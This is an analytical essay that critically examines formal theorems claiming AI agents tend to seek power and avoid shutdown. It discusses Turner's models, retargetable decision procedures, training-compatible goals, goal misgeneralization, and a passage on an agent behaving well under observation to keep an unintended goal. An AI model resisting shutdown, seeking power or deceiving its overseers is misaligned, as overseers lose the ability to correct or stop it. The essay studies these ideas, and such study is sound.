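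But a goal can be possible without being likely. Turner asked ofer to write a reward function over the states of Pac-Man that would make a far-sighted agent begin by circling the level counterclockwise. Such functions exist but seem hard to write down, whereas rewarding that sequence of moves directly is easy. This suggests that goals about results restrict behaviour more than goals about moves, even though neither kind guarantees any particular behaviour.

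Another suggestion from ofer was to treat goals with shorter descriptions as more probable. This would exclude goals made up of trillions of unrelated numbers. Turner doubted that it would necessarily restore the tendency to seek power, because a simple goal can also refer to actions, such as pressing a certain button at the fifth step. He seems right that simplicity alone doesn't determine whether a goal is about outcomes or actions.

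### When similar outcomes have similar values

One reader of Gallow's draft objected to its independent utilities and suggested using a Gaussian process instead. A Gaussian process is a way to draw a random function whose values at nearby points tend to be close together.

We can illustrate this roughly on the number line by giving the same utility to any two positions that round to the same multiple of ten. The 21 positions that small edits can reach then count as only three different outcomes, while technology can reach 19, including those three. If the utilities of these 19 outcomes are independent, technology is strictly better in 16 cases out of 19, or about 84 per cent, and never worse. When every position had an independent utility, technology was strictly better in only 43 per cent of cases. The extra precision of small edits no longer helps, because it only lets the agent choose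 between positions it values equally.

However, a different idea of similarity can make technology useless. If the agent cares only whether it ends to the left of 0, at 0 or to the right, small edits can achieve any of these outcomes. The objection to independence is correct, but it doesn't by itself support instrumental convergence. We also need to know which similarities matter to the agent.

Turner addressed this problem by studying goals that depend only on certain features of a state. In one example, an agent can go left to either of two end states or right to any of three. The states on the left are triangles, and those on the right are circles or stars. If each end state has its own random reward, the best one is on the right in three-fifths of cases. If the reward depends only on shape, that share rises to two-thirds, because two of the three shapes are on the right. So ignoring some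 differences between states can make a tendency slightly stronger.

Changing how outcomes are described can also remove a bias toward survival. Suppose an agent can reach a thousand end states if it survives and only one if it dies, but its rewards depend only on whether it is alive. The thousand states then count as a single outcome, so equal numbers of possible reward assignments favour survival and death.

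Features cause a further difficulty for the theorems, which compare each goal with rearranged versions of itself. When rewards depend on features, the rearranged version has to be a goal that someone might plausibly specify, and sometimes there isn't one. Turner considers an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it has at the end. If at least one resource has a positive weight, he expects training to produce an agent that gathers it. If all the weights are negative, he expects the agent to learn to throw its resources away. Rearranging negative weights can't make any of them positive, so it can't turn the second kind of goal into the first. Our expectations should therefore depend on which weights people are likely to choose, and they would normally choose some positive ones for an agent they want to win.

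### Which descriptions are realistic?

A realistic description has to distinguish two outcomes if the agent might prefer one to the other, and treat them as the same if it wouldn't care which occurred. An agent can care about means as well as ends, so the description may need to include more than final results. But Gallow gives each history an independent utility, which distinguishes far too many outcomes. Even the ten moves on the number line would require 78,732 independent utilities. Of the sequences of small edits, 8,953 end back at 0, and the agent would value each one separately. No finite system could store such a list for the real world. It would have to calculate a history's value from a limited number of features, so histories with the same features would get the same value.

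This also counts against assigning a reward to each state of a game independently, as Turner and colleagues do with Pac-Man. There are far too many possible screens for a system to have a separate attitude to each. But describing outcomes as states has one advantage over describing them as histories, as Gallow does. Goals about states ignore how the agent reached them, and many ordinary goals largely ignore this too.

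The features used to describe outcomes should include some about how the agent acted. Suppose the agent on the number line wants to end near a target between −100 and 100, but dislikes using technology as much as it dislikes missing the target by 20 steps. Technology is still strictly better for 130 of the 201 targets. If the agent dislikes using technology more than missing the target by 80 steps, technology is better for none. A rule against some means can therefore change an agent's behavior a lot, but how much depends on how strongly the agent cares about the rule, which we can't learn by counting outcomes.

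A fair comparison also needs the same level of detail on both sides. Turner notes in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* that his results stay the same if we split every outcome into the same number of finer ones. For example, an agent could have one option if it dies and ten if it lives, or two and twenty, with the same result. A reader pointed out, and Turner agreed, that splitting the outcomes on only one side would change the ratio, so whichever part of the world a modeller describes in more detail would dominate. This is a serious risk when someone models shutdown, because it is natural to list many things that a running system could do but represent the whole future after shutdown as a single state.

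The descriptions that seem most realistic therefore use a moderate number of features, some about results and some about conduct, and apply them equally to futures with and without the agent. These descriptions give instrumental convergence some support, but only for certain goals. Like an agent whose target is far out of reach, an agent that wants as many decimals of pi as possible will nearly always benefit from more computers. An agent that wants only the first thousand decimals can already get them with one computer, so a second is of no use unless the agent also cares about something else, such as finishing sooner.

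## Does it matter that the modelled agent is a perfect optimizer?

An agent that wants to calculate as many decimals of pi as possible would benefit from more computers, but it will try to get them only if it works out that they would help. The best-known models leave out this step, because in them the agent follows the best possible policy, however hard that policy is to find. No agent, not even a superintelligence, could do this in a world as complicated as ours, because there are far too many possible policies to search. We therefore need to know how much the models' results depend on this assumption.

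### A cow of infinite weight

Turner argued about this with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in the comments on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of brief posts on the AI Alignment Forum. Ngo had questioned the claim that most utility functions give an agent convergent instrumental goals. When Turner said he had mostly been discussing optimal policies, Ngo answered that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". His example was the optimal policy for humans, which would be the arrangement of neurons that maximizes reproductive fitness. People with that arrangement would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but this doesn't help us predict what actual people do.

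Turner gave two reasons for studying the optimum anyway. First, researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably reach the optimal policy in the end. Anyone who thinks a design would be dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should therefore have a strong argument for why. Second, optimal agents are a sensible place to start because it is easier to prove things about them than about nearly optimal ones.

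Ngo thought the convergence proofs had almost no bearing on practice. As Turner acknowledged, they cover algorithms that store a separate table entry for each state, which nobody uses for serious tasks. Modern systems use neural networks that generalize from states they have encountered to new ones, and Ngo said that almost none of the interesting proofs hold for them. He added that he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy in StarCraft but could still say that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays the game, would not take over the world.

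Turner then compared his models to the spherical cow in the joke about physicists. He argued that someone who starts with a sphere and then asks which differences from real cows matter is better off than someone who refuses to think about spherical cows at all. Ngo replied that Turner's cow also had infinite weight, so the model that seemed to predict the cow would roll downhill really predicted that it would swallow the nearby fabric of spacetime, including the hill.

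He argued that an optimal policy is a different phenomenon from intelligence, not a rough version of it. He called it a cheat sheet because it lists the right action for every state. Skill is a way of finding good actions without such a list. The two lead to the same moves in noughts and crosses, but we can't infer that they would stay similar in a world where nobody could write the list.

Turner fell back on the more modest argument that although we may not know what a superintelligence will do, we can sometimes rule things out. He was confident, for example, that Garry Kasparov wouldn't let him checkmate him in two moves. Similarly, if we can see that most goals are easier to achieve by avoiding shutdown, then an agent that is smarter than us can see it too.

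This argument is better than the one about convergence, because it doesn't require any agent to reach the optimum. But it only works for advantages that a real agent could discover. In Turner's counterexample, the laws of physics would turn an agent into a god if it performed some convoluted series of acts. Nearly every optimal agent would begin the series immediately, but a real one might never find it. It would be easier to discover that avoiding shutdown is useful, since even we can see why. But finding a way to avoid it may be much harder when the operators are determined to switch the agent off.

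Turner later changed his mind and wrote that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies. He said that failing to listen was a serious error that made his own work much less impactful. He still thinks the theorems are interesting for understanding agents that plan with an internal utility function and a model of the world, but he no longer thinks we can learn much from them by considering the policy that would earn the most reward in training.

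On this reading, we should count only the options an agent knows how to bring about. Suppose there are nine end states besides shutdown. If the agent knows how to reach all nine, it prefers at least one of them to shutdown in 90 per cent of the possible arrangements of its rewards. If it knows how to reach only two, the figure falls to about 67 per cent. If it doesn't know how to reach any, it has nothing to gain by resisting shutdown.

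### Redirecting a decision procedure

The theorems do not need perfect optimization. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces it with retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing a parameter can redirect it to other outcomes. The parameter is usually a goal, such as a utility function, but it can be anything that affects the choice.

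Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. As before, the orbit of a parameter setting contains all the rearrangements of it. A procedure is n-retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are n ways of rearranging settings that meet two conditions:

1. Each of them turns every setting that makes A the likelier choice into one that makes B likelier.
2. Two different ones never produce the same setting, even if they start from different settings.

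The theorem is then:

If a procedure is n-retargetable from A to B, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

To prove this, we apply each of the n rearrangements to all the settings in an orbit that favour A. Each rearrangement produces as many new settings as we started with, all of which favour B. No two rearrangements produce the same setting, so at least n times as many settings in the orbit favour B as favour A. Turner and colleagues' 2021 definition of "most" is the case where n is 1.

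A satisficer, unlike an optimizer, accepts any outcome that is good enough. In the formal version, it chooses at random among these outcomes. Suppose again that an agent can shut down or carry on to A or B, and that these three end states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. The satisficer accepts anything worth at least 2. In the two arrangements where shutdown is worth 1, only A and B are good enough, so the agent always carries on. In the other four, shutdown and one other state are good enough, so the agent is equally likely to shut down or carry on.

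The following table compares the satisficer with other procedures. It counts how many of the six arrangements make each choice likelier.

| Procedure | Carrying on likelier | Shutdown likelier | Equally likely | Average chance of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Takes anything worth at least 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2/3 |
| Takes the lowest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
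| Picks an end state at random | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Always shuts down | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The average is the same for the first four procedures because they distinguish the end states only by their rewards. Over all six arrangements, each procedure therefore chooses each end state equally often, and the agent has to carry on to reach two of the three. So the tendency to carry on comes from the number of end states, not from how well the agent optimizes.

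An agent that only aims for "good enough", called a satisficer, is not necessarily safe. Suppose there are ten end states, including shutdown, and the satisficer picks at random from the best five. Even when shutdown is one of those five, the agent avoids it four times out of five, because the other four states require it to keep running.

But the random choice is an assumption too. A lazy satisficer might shut down whenever shutdown was good enough, because that takes the least effort. In the example with three end states, it would shut down in four of the six arrangements. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A doesn't always stop it from shutting down, because shutdown's reward might only fall from 3 to 2, which is still good enough. A real satisficer would probably consider its options in some order and stop at the first acceptable one, so we would need to know the order to predict whether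 it avoids shutdown.

### Random destinations and random steering

The theorem applies so broadly that it covers some procedures that don't seem to seek anything. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man into a ghost only if the number is 1, so five of the six settings keep him alive. By the paper's standard, this procedure tends to seek power, since a living Pac-Man has more options than a dead one. But it has no goals and makes no plans, and nobody would worry that it might resist its operators. The theorem shows that certain procedures tend to choose from the larger set of outcomes, but not that they would overcome obstacles to do so, which is what makes power-seeking dangerous.

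Picking an end state at random and then reaching it still takes skill. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. If Pac-Man moved at random, he would probably soon run into a ghost, but to reach a randomly chosen end state, he has to survive until he gets there. So this example drops the assumption that the agent chooses the best outcome but keeps the assumption that it can bring about whichever outcome it chooses.

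It also matters what we can redirect the procedure towards. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts at the top of a ladder with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down. If we can redirect a procedure to any action, and it responds only to the rewards for the actions themselves, at least four times as many settings favour the other actions as favour climbing down, so most settings get the player killed. But if we can redirect it to different final outcomes, most settings lead it to climb down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli say that retargetability over actions "seems less concerning" than retargetability over outcomes, but is also less useful in practice.

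The paper acknowledges two other cases where its results shouldn't worry us. The first is an AI system that shares our interests, since we might want a map-making robot to prevent its own deactivation. The second is a system that we can't redirect, such as one that copies what people do and has no utility function to change. The theorem therefore doesn't support a prediction about superintelligence until someone shows that a superintelligence's decisions are retargetable, and over which outcomes.

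### Does better training lead to more retargetable agents?

Turner and Tadepalli think that retargetability increases with capability. They illustrate this with reinforcement learning, a method that trains an agent by rewarding some of its behaviour. The DQN algorithm is so bad at exploring *Montezuma's Revenge* that it never learns to leave the first room. Changing the rewards can't redirect it to the treasures in other rooms, because it never finds them.

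A better algorithm can also explore the next three rooms. The first room contains a key, and one of the others contains a sword. If the trained agent stays in the first room because the key carries a larger reward, we can swap the two rewards and the algorithm will train an agent that leaves to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that is much better at exploring, to be even more retargetable. They speculate that algorithms often impress us because we can redirect them to different outcomes.

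This is a more promising link between intelligence and power-seeking than the one Turner defended against Ngo. It depends on how many outcomes training can lead the agent to, not on how close the agent is to an optimum that nobody could reach. Developers have a commercial reason to want training methods that work for many tasks. But the outcomes they can train a system towards may not include any that require power over people. For example, a company might retrain a cleaning robot for a thousand buildings without giving it a task that would be easier if nobody could switch it off.

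Turner and Tadepalli label some of this as speculation. They prove their theorem about retargetable procedures, but their argument about learning in *Montezuma's Revenge* is only partly formal. To extend that argument to the real world, they suppose that a highly capable agent may develop internal goals and that different rewards would produce different goals.

Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that the tendency appears before training reaches the optimum. Suppose a series of procedures, each running one step longer than the last, converges to a procedure that tends to favour the larger set. Under "rather mild conditions", they expect every procedure after some point in the series to have this tendency. If they are right, part of Turner's first reason for studying optimal policies still holds. But that point could come long after any real training run would end, which is much the same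 problem that Ngo saw in the convergence proofs.

### Would a superintelligence maximize expected utility?

Most of these procedures still rely on a utility function, even if they don't maximize it. A well-known argument for expecting a superintelligence to have one is that other agents could exploit it if it didn't act as if it were maximizing expected utility.

Suppose the calculator of pi prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will give up 1,000 decimals to swap its computer for one it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it C, then B, then A again. It accepts each time, so it ends up with the computer it started with and 3,000 fewer decimals, and the trader can begin again. An agent like this keeps losing resources to others, so its developers have a reason to fix or replace it, and it has a reason to fix itself. If this process weeds out every agent that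 others can exploit, the agents that remain should act as if they maximize expected utility.

Harris, who traces the argument to Omohundro, breaks it down into three claims:

- AI systems will avoid exploitation.
- To avoid exploitation, an agent must maximize expected utility.
- We can predict how an agent that maximizes expected utility will behave.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, rejects all three. They are easy to doubt. A trader can exploit the calculator only by knowing its preferences and offering the right exchanges in the right order. If nobody does this, its preferences may never harm it. Checking every preference for consistency would also take effort, which might outweigh the harm from an occasional bad trade. The risk of exploitation therefore seems to select only weakly for consistent preferences, at least in a system whose developers mostly care about whether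 it does its job.

An agent can also avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. A system might value both decimals of pi and mathematical proofs, but have no settled view about how to compare them. It might prefer 100 million decimals to 99 million, but have no preference between a particular proof and either number of decimals. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the proof would need the same utility as both numbers of decimals, while 100 million would need more utility than 99 million.

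This system might exchange 100 million decimals for the proof and then exchange the proof for 99 million, which would make it exploitable. It can protect itself by never choosing something worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up 100 million decimals, it would refuse to accept 99 million. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has defended a rule of this kind. The agent has to remember which options it turned down, but it doesn't have to fill the gaps in its preferences.

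An agent that follows this rule may still act as if it were maximizing *some* utility function, because after the first exchange it behaves as if the proof were worth more than 99 million decimals. But counting this as maximization makes the conclusion much less informative, since any behaviour maximizes some utility function over whole histories. Even an agent that keeps trading its computers in a circle could be maximizing the number of trades it makes.

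So the argument from exploitation leaves open whether a superintelligence will resemble the agents in the models. Developers may build systems that plan by comparing outcomes because such systems are useful, whether or not anyone would exploit the alternatives.

### Which mistakes make a difference?

With the spherical cow comparison, Turner treats perfect optimization as what Musgrave calls a heuristic assumption, as do Benson-Tilsen and Soares. The work on retargetability partly shows what happens when we drop this assumption. But anyone who uses the 2021 theorems to predict what a real superintelligence would do must make what Musgrave calls a negligibility assumption, that the difference between the real agent and an optimal one has almost no effect on whether the agent seeks power.

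Ngo denies this. His objection in effect requires perfect optimization to be a domain assumption, one that limits the theorems to worlds small enough for an agent to look up the best action in every situation. Turner's later view also limits the domain, but to agents that plan with an internal utility function. A superintelligence might be such an agent, though nobody can yet show that it would be.

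The example with three end states suggests that whether the difference is negligible depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes. Suppose it misjudges all the rewards so badly that it chooses almost at random. It still carries on about two-thirds of the time, because its mistakes don't favour any of the end states. Now suppose it judges the rewards perfectly, but half the time when it wants to reach A or B, it can't find a way and shuts down instead. Then it carries on only a third of the time. An agent with a strong habit of obeying shutdown commands might never carry on, whatever the rewards.

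Greater intelligence should help an agent find more ways to get what it wants, so failures of that kind should become rarer. But it wouldn't obviously remove a habit of obeying, especially if the agent's developers had trained it to obey.

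## Can a goal drawn at random stand in for a goal learned in training?

Developers choose training tasks and examples, reward some behaviour, discourage the rest, and deploy the system if they like what it does, so its goals aren't drawn at random. Gallow grants that training may favour some goals over others, but he sets this aside in his model. Whether we can learn anything about trained agents by counting possible goals depends on what we take the count to mean.

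### Two readings of "most goals"

The claim that most goals favour avoiding shutdown could mean two things. It could describe our uncertainty about what a future system will want. We have no reason to think one arrangement of its rewards is more likely than another, so we treat them all as equally likely. It could also be a prediction that if developers trained many such systems, most would end up with goals that favour avoiding shutdown.

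Suppose nine out of ten possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, and a developer trains one system and runs a million copies of it. On the ignorance reading, we should be 90 per cent confident that the system prefers to avoid shutdown. But all the copies have the same goal, so we should expect either all or none of them to prefer avoiding shutdown, and observing a few should change our confidence a great deal. On the training reading, 90 per cent is the share of training runs that produce a goal favouring shutdown avoidance. That share doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and we can learn it only by studying training.

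Turner and colleagues mostly treat the distribution of reward functions as a description of our ignorance. It represents "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", for instance when someone wants to reason about future agents whose details are unknown. They leave it to later work to extend the theory from optimal policies to learned ones.

However, they point out that their theorems also hold when we know exactly which reward function the agent will optimize. Suppose we know that an agent gives shutdown a reward of 3, A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. It will shut down. Carrying on is still best in four of the six arrangements of these rewards, but this agent has one of the other two.

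To predict what a trained agent will do from a count of goals, we therefore need some reason to think that training produces goals from the larger group about as often as their number suggests. Thorstad makes a similar complaint, which he calls "designer neutrality". We want to know what is likely to happen given the choices designers will make, not what might happen if nobody used any judgment. A theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgment. Thorstad says that choosing good rewards may well be hard, but that someone has to argue for that.

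### An agent that wants to shut down

Thorstad presses the point with an agent in the eight-state world of two rooms and a shutdown state. It gives the states these values:

(3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1)

The 3 is the value of shutdown, and the next 0 is the value of the starting state. The rest are the values of the doorway and two corners of the left-hand room, then the doorway and two corners of the right-hand room. The agent shuts itself down because it values nothing else as much. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a corner on the right, we get (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and an agent with these values goes right. If we instead swap it with that of a corner on the left, we get (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), and the agent goes left.

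There are 1,680 ways to assign these eight values to the eight states. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, entering a room is better than shutdown in 1,210 of them (about 72 per cent) and worse in 321. In the other 149, shutdown ties with the best room.

Thorstad calls this "motivationally inert". The agent maximizes its own values, not rearrangements of them, so the 1,210 arrangements have no effect on what it does. He thinks the most natural way to make them relevant is to say that the agent was lucky. On this interpretation, it could easily have ended up with another arrangement if its designers had built it slightly differently or trained it in a slightly different environment. Designers who train many such agents should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

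He answers with an example about himself. He can help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values would make him think robbery mildly good and helping terrible. Perhaps some people have had such values, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have been one of them, even with different parents and a different upbringing. Adding more possible crimes increases the share of arrangements that rank a crime highest, but it doesn't make him any more likely to have grown up a criminal. If he could also blackmail or murder her, at −150 and −500, 18 of the 24 arrangements of the four values would rank a crime highest. With 99 possible crimes, 99 per cent would.

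Thorstad thinks the same is true of the agent that wants to shut down, especially if the alternatives would gravely harm humanity. A superintelligence could conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering everyone even if its training data and its capacity for moral learning were far from perfect.

### How easily could the values have been different?

The example shows that counting rearrangements does not measure how easily values could have been different. But the example favours Thorstad, because the swap turns a decent person into a monster. The agent that wants to shut down prefers shutdown to its best alternative by only 3 to 2. If it assigned 4 to one corner where it could stay, it would keep running, even with all its other values unchanged.

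We can also model training with random errors instead of rearrangements. Suppose training is meant to give shutdown a value of 3 and every alternative a value of 2, but each value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. With only one alternative, about 8 per cent of trained agents will prefer it to shutdown. With a hundred alternatives and independent errors, about two-thirds of agents will prefer at least one of them to shutdown. But if the agent sees all hundred as the same sort of thing, so that training gets them all wrong by the same amount, only about 8 per cent will.

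So the number of options can matter, but only if training makes separate errors about many of them and those errors are large enough compared with the gap between the values. That is why it doesn't matter in the case of the old lady, where the gap is 101. Even if the errors were twenty times as large, almost nobody would come to prefer one of the hundred crimes. An upbringing also teaches people about harming others in general rather than about each crime separately. To know which case a superintelligence resembles, we would need to know how large the errors from its training are and whether they are correlated.

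Some errors in learned goals are easy to predict, because training can't distinguish between two goals that earn the same reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it still collected many keys, though most were useless. This is a case of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation.

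The count gives equal weight to the goal of collecting keys and the goal of standing in the top left-hand corner, although training was much more likely to give this agent the first. If an agent learns a goal other than the intended one, that goal is probably something that correlated with reward in training, and such goals are a small and unusual part of all possible goals.

Thorstad accepts that goals can misgeneralize but expects the errors to shrink as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. He says that no known case comes close to the degree of misgeneralization needed for catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research.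 It refused and gave moral reasons.

The answer is good evidence that the model understood the objection, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do with a real opportunity to take control. Training can include millions of conversations about right and wrong but hardly any real opportunities to seize power, because nobody could safely provide them. Similarly, we can be more confident that someone wouldn't rob an old lady than that they would behave well with absolute power, because we have seen people in the first situation much more often.

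### Goals that fit the training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) is the main attempt to connect the theorems to training. Krakovna and Kramar count only the goals that would fit the agent's behaviour in training.

The training-compatible goal set contains every goal, represented as a reward function, for which the trained agent acts optimally in all the states it visited in training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level in training, so the set includes both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end.

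Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it never visited in training. One act is certain to lead to a shutdown state, which is also new. The other acts lead to other new states, and the agent can't get back to any state from training. Some of the new states are recurrent, meaning the agent can make sure it keeps returning to them. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it collects the reward for a recurrent state on every visit.

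Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted as usual. If the agent can go straight to the state and stay there, and γ is 0.99, then

V = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

Suppose the agent's goal gives shutdown a reward of 1 and this state a reward of 0.005. Staying there forever is worth 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, so the agent shuts down if it has no better option. If we swap the two rewards, staying is worth 100 and shutdown 0.005, so the agent avoids shutdown. The same reasoning works for any recurrent state with a V greater than 1, as long as no reward is negative. Because training didn't involve either state, the new goal should fit the agent's behaviour in training as well as the old one did.

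If there are n such recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown yields n goals that favour avoiding it, one for each possible swap. Krakovna and Kramar show that these swaps never produce the same goal twice, so the procedure is retargetable and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies. An agent whose goal is drawn uniformly at random from the training-compatible set therefore has at least an n/(n + 1) chance of avoiding shutdown, which is 90 per cent for nine recurrent states. As the agent becomes more far-sighted, more states meet the condition, so this minimum can only rise.

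One step of the proof needs a condition that Krakovna and Kramar don't list. They assume that the agent can't get from the new states back to the training states, but the proof also needs a limit on getting from the training states to the new ones. For example, the new states might be behind a door that the agent could have opened in training but never did. A swap could then put a large reward behind the door, so leaving it closed would no longer be optimal and the new goal would not be training-compatible. The result holds if the agent could not have reached the new states from the training states, as when the developers move it to a different environment.

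### Which assumptions carry the result?

Krakovna and Kramar state their simplifying assumptions and would like later work to relax them. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that this goal is drawn at random from the goals compatible with its training, that rewards are never negative, that the agent is far-sighted, that the world is finite, and that the new situation is completely separate from training.

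The assumption that the agent collects shutdown's reward only once matters a lot. Suppose the agent can either shut down or stay in a single recurrent state, and the two rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. With a γ of 0.99, the agent shuts down only if shutdown's reward is at least a hundred times the other one, so it avoids shutdown 99.5 per cent of the time. In the 2021 model, an agent that has shut down stays in the shutdown state and keeps collecting its reward, which would lower the figure to 50 per cent. Neither assumption is obviously right, since an agent might care about the whole future after its shutdown or not at all.

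Allowing negative rewards also brings the figure down to 50 per cent if the rewards are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With nine such states instead of one, the agent would avoid shutdown in about 99.8 per cent of cases, because at least one of the nine would almost always have a positive reward. But this depends on the rewards being independent. If every moment of running carried a negative reward, perhaps because developers had penalized the agent for taking too long, it would shut down however many states there were.

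The random draw is the most doubtful assumption, as CoinRun shows. The levels with the coin in a different place were new, so by the definition almost any pattern of rewards in them fits the training. An agent whose goal was drawn uniformly at random would most likely have headed for some arbitrary spot. The actual agent went to the end of the level, which would be a remarkable coincidence unless its behaviour in the new levels depended on what had earned rewards in the old ones.

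The assumption leads to even stranger results for shutdown. Suppose developers press a stop button ten thousand times in training and reward the agent whenever it lets them. If they then paint the walls a different colour and the agent can see the walls, every state is new, and the model draws the agent's attitude to the button at random, as if the training had never happened. Krakovna and Kramar limit the random draw to goals that fit the training, but that limit has no effect in the situation that concerns them.

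Turner has made a similar objection, and Krakovna accepts that the training-compatible set can't generally predict what an agent will do in a new situation. She thinks it can still predict a tendency to seek power. That would be right if the goals that real training produces shared this tendency with the rest of the set. But we would have to study those goals to find out whether they do, and once we knew, we wouldn't need to count the goals in the set.

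Turner has since pointed out that his own power-seeking theorems treat reward functions as a reasonable description of a trained agent's goals, which he now argues is often wrong. Rewards in training change a network's parameters and so affect how it behaves elsewhere, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward outside training. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reads his argument as a general caution against inferring what trained policies do from what optimal policies do, and applies it to Krakovna and Kramar's result too.

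Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent has *some* goal of the right form, but not that it pursues the reward it received in training. Ngo and colleagues have a looser account, in which a system plans towards goals if it represents outcomes it could influence, predicts which plans would lead to which outcomes, and consistently uses these predictions to bring about the outcomes it favours. They call it an important open question how far existing systems do this, but expect developers to build systems that do, because planning is useful for long tasks.

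According to *The Veto Variable*, Krakovna and Kramar's result "moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it". This slightly overstates the move away from optimality, because the proof still assumes that the agent finds the best policy for its learned goal, even in a situation that has nothing in common with its training.

### The goals that training makes likely

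A commenter on Gallow's draft went further and thought that phrases like "most goals" are highly arbitrary at best. In the commenter's view, the only non-arbitrary probabilities for goals are the ones that actual training procedures induce, which answers Gallow's question about which distribution his critics would prefer. The commenter found it far from obvious that these probabilities favour dangerous goals.

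The commenter is right about which distribution we would need in order to predict an agent's behaviour. But nobody knows what that distribution is for a superintelligence, because nobody knows how developers would train one. Developers also use different data, tasks and rewards, and change them from one system to the next, so there are many such distributions. If we average over all the ways developers might train a superintelligence, we have to decide how likely each one is, which brings back some of the arbitrariness.

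Training could make power-seeking goals either more or less common than a random draw would. Developers want useful systems that people can switch off, so they have reasons to train against resistance to shutdown. But the agent that collected useless keys had apparently come to want something that was only a means to its goal in training. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with many tasks, so training on many tasks might lead an agent to value them for their own sake. Power-seeking could then arise even if most possible goals didn't favour it.

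An earlier version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) describes another route. Suppose an agent has an ambitious goal that its developers didn't intend, and understands that they will penalize bad behaviour. It behaves well while they are watching and earns high rewards, which reinforce the goal that led it to behave well. If this is right, training may fail to remove such a goal. But an agent that simply wants to do what its developers ask would earn high rewards too. The argument is therefore a reason to trust good behaviour in training less, but it doesn't establish how often the unwanted goal appears in the first place.

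A defender of the random draw could answer that our ignorance of what training produces is a reason for caution. Ngo and colleagues make a similar argument when they defend informal reasoning about future systems. They argue that nobody can yet verify that neural networks are reliable, because their workings are largely opaque. New behaviour can also appear with little warning, and progress is fast enough that clear evidence may come too late.

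This is convincing as an argument for caution. Someone who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous has a good reason not to eat it, even if most mushrooms are harmless, but their uncertainty isn't evidence that 90 per cent of mushrooms are poisonous. Similarly, our ignorance about trained agents can justify testing a system carefully or delaying its release, but it isn't evidence that nine out of ten would resist shutdown.

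We can combine the theorem with our uncertainty about training. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that training leaves a system's attitudes to unfamiliar outcomes effectively random, and that otherwise the system will accept shutdown. If nine out of ten random goals would make a system prefer to avoid shutdown, the overall chance that it has that preference is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18 per cent. If 999 out of 1,000 random goals would, the chance would still be just under 20 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on the 20 per cent estimate, which doesn't come from the theorem.

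Filling this gap would narrow the claim that the theorems support. Tarsney notes that results with substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals or environment give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which is about a wide range of goals and situations. But we can accept a narrower result if we want to predict what a particular kind of system will do. It would be more useful to know that training on long tasks usually makes agents value resources than to know that they would value resources under most goals that nobody will ever give them. Part of what we would need to know is whether the most advanced trained systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable, which *The Veto Variable* describes as an open empirical question.

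## What changes when power has a cost and other agents respond?

Whether an agent would try to gain power depends both on what training makes it want and on what it would have to risk or give up in the attempt. In the worlds that Turner and colleagues study, an agent gets more options just by entering the right room, and nobody tries to stop it. In Tarsney's more general framework, an agent may have to take a risk to gain power, so we can ask how large a risk it would accept.

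### Decision trees and lotteries

Tarsney represents a series of choices as a decision tree. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, and at a chance node each branch has a fixed probability. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice node, which may include choosing a branch at random. The tree and the strategy together determine the probability of each outcome, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery.

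In Tarsney's sense, an agent has more power at a point in the decision tree where it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. The calculator of pi, for example, can first choose between two lotteries. One gives it 100 million decimals for certain, and the other gives it a 60 per cent chance of 180 million and a 40 per cent chance of none. Once it commits to its present computer, only the first lottery is left, so it has less power.

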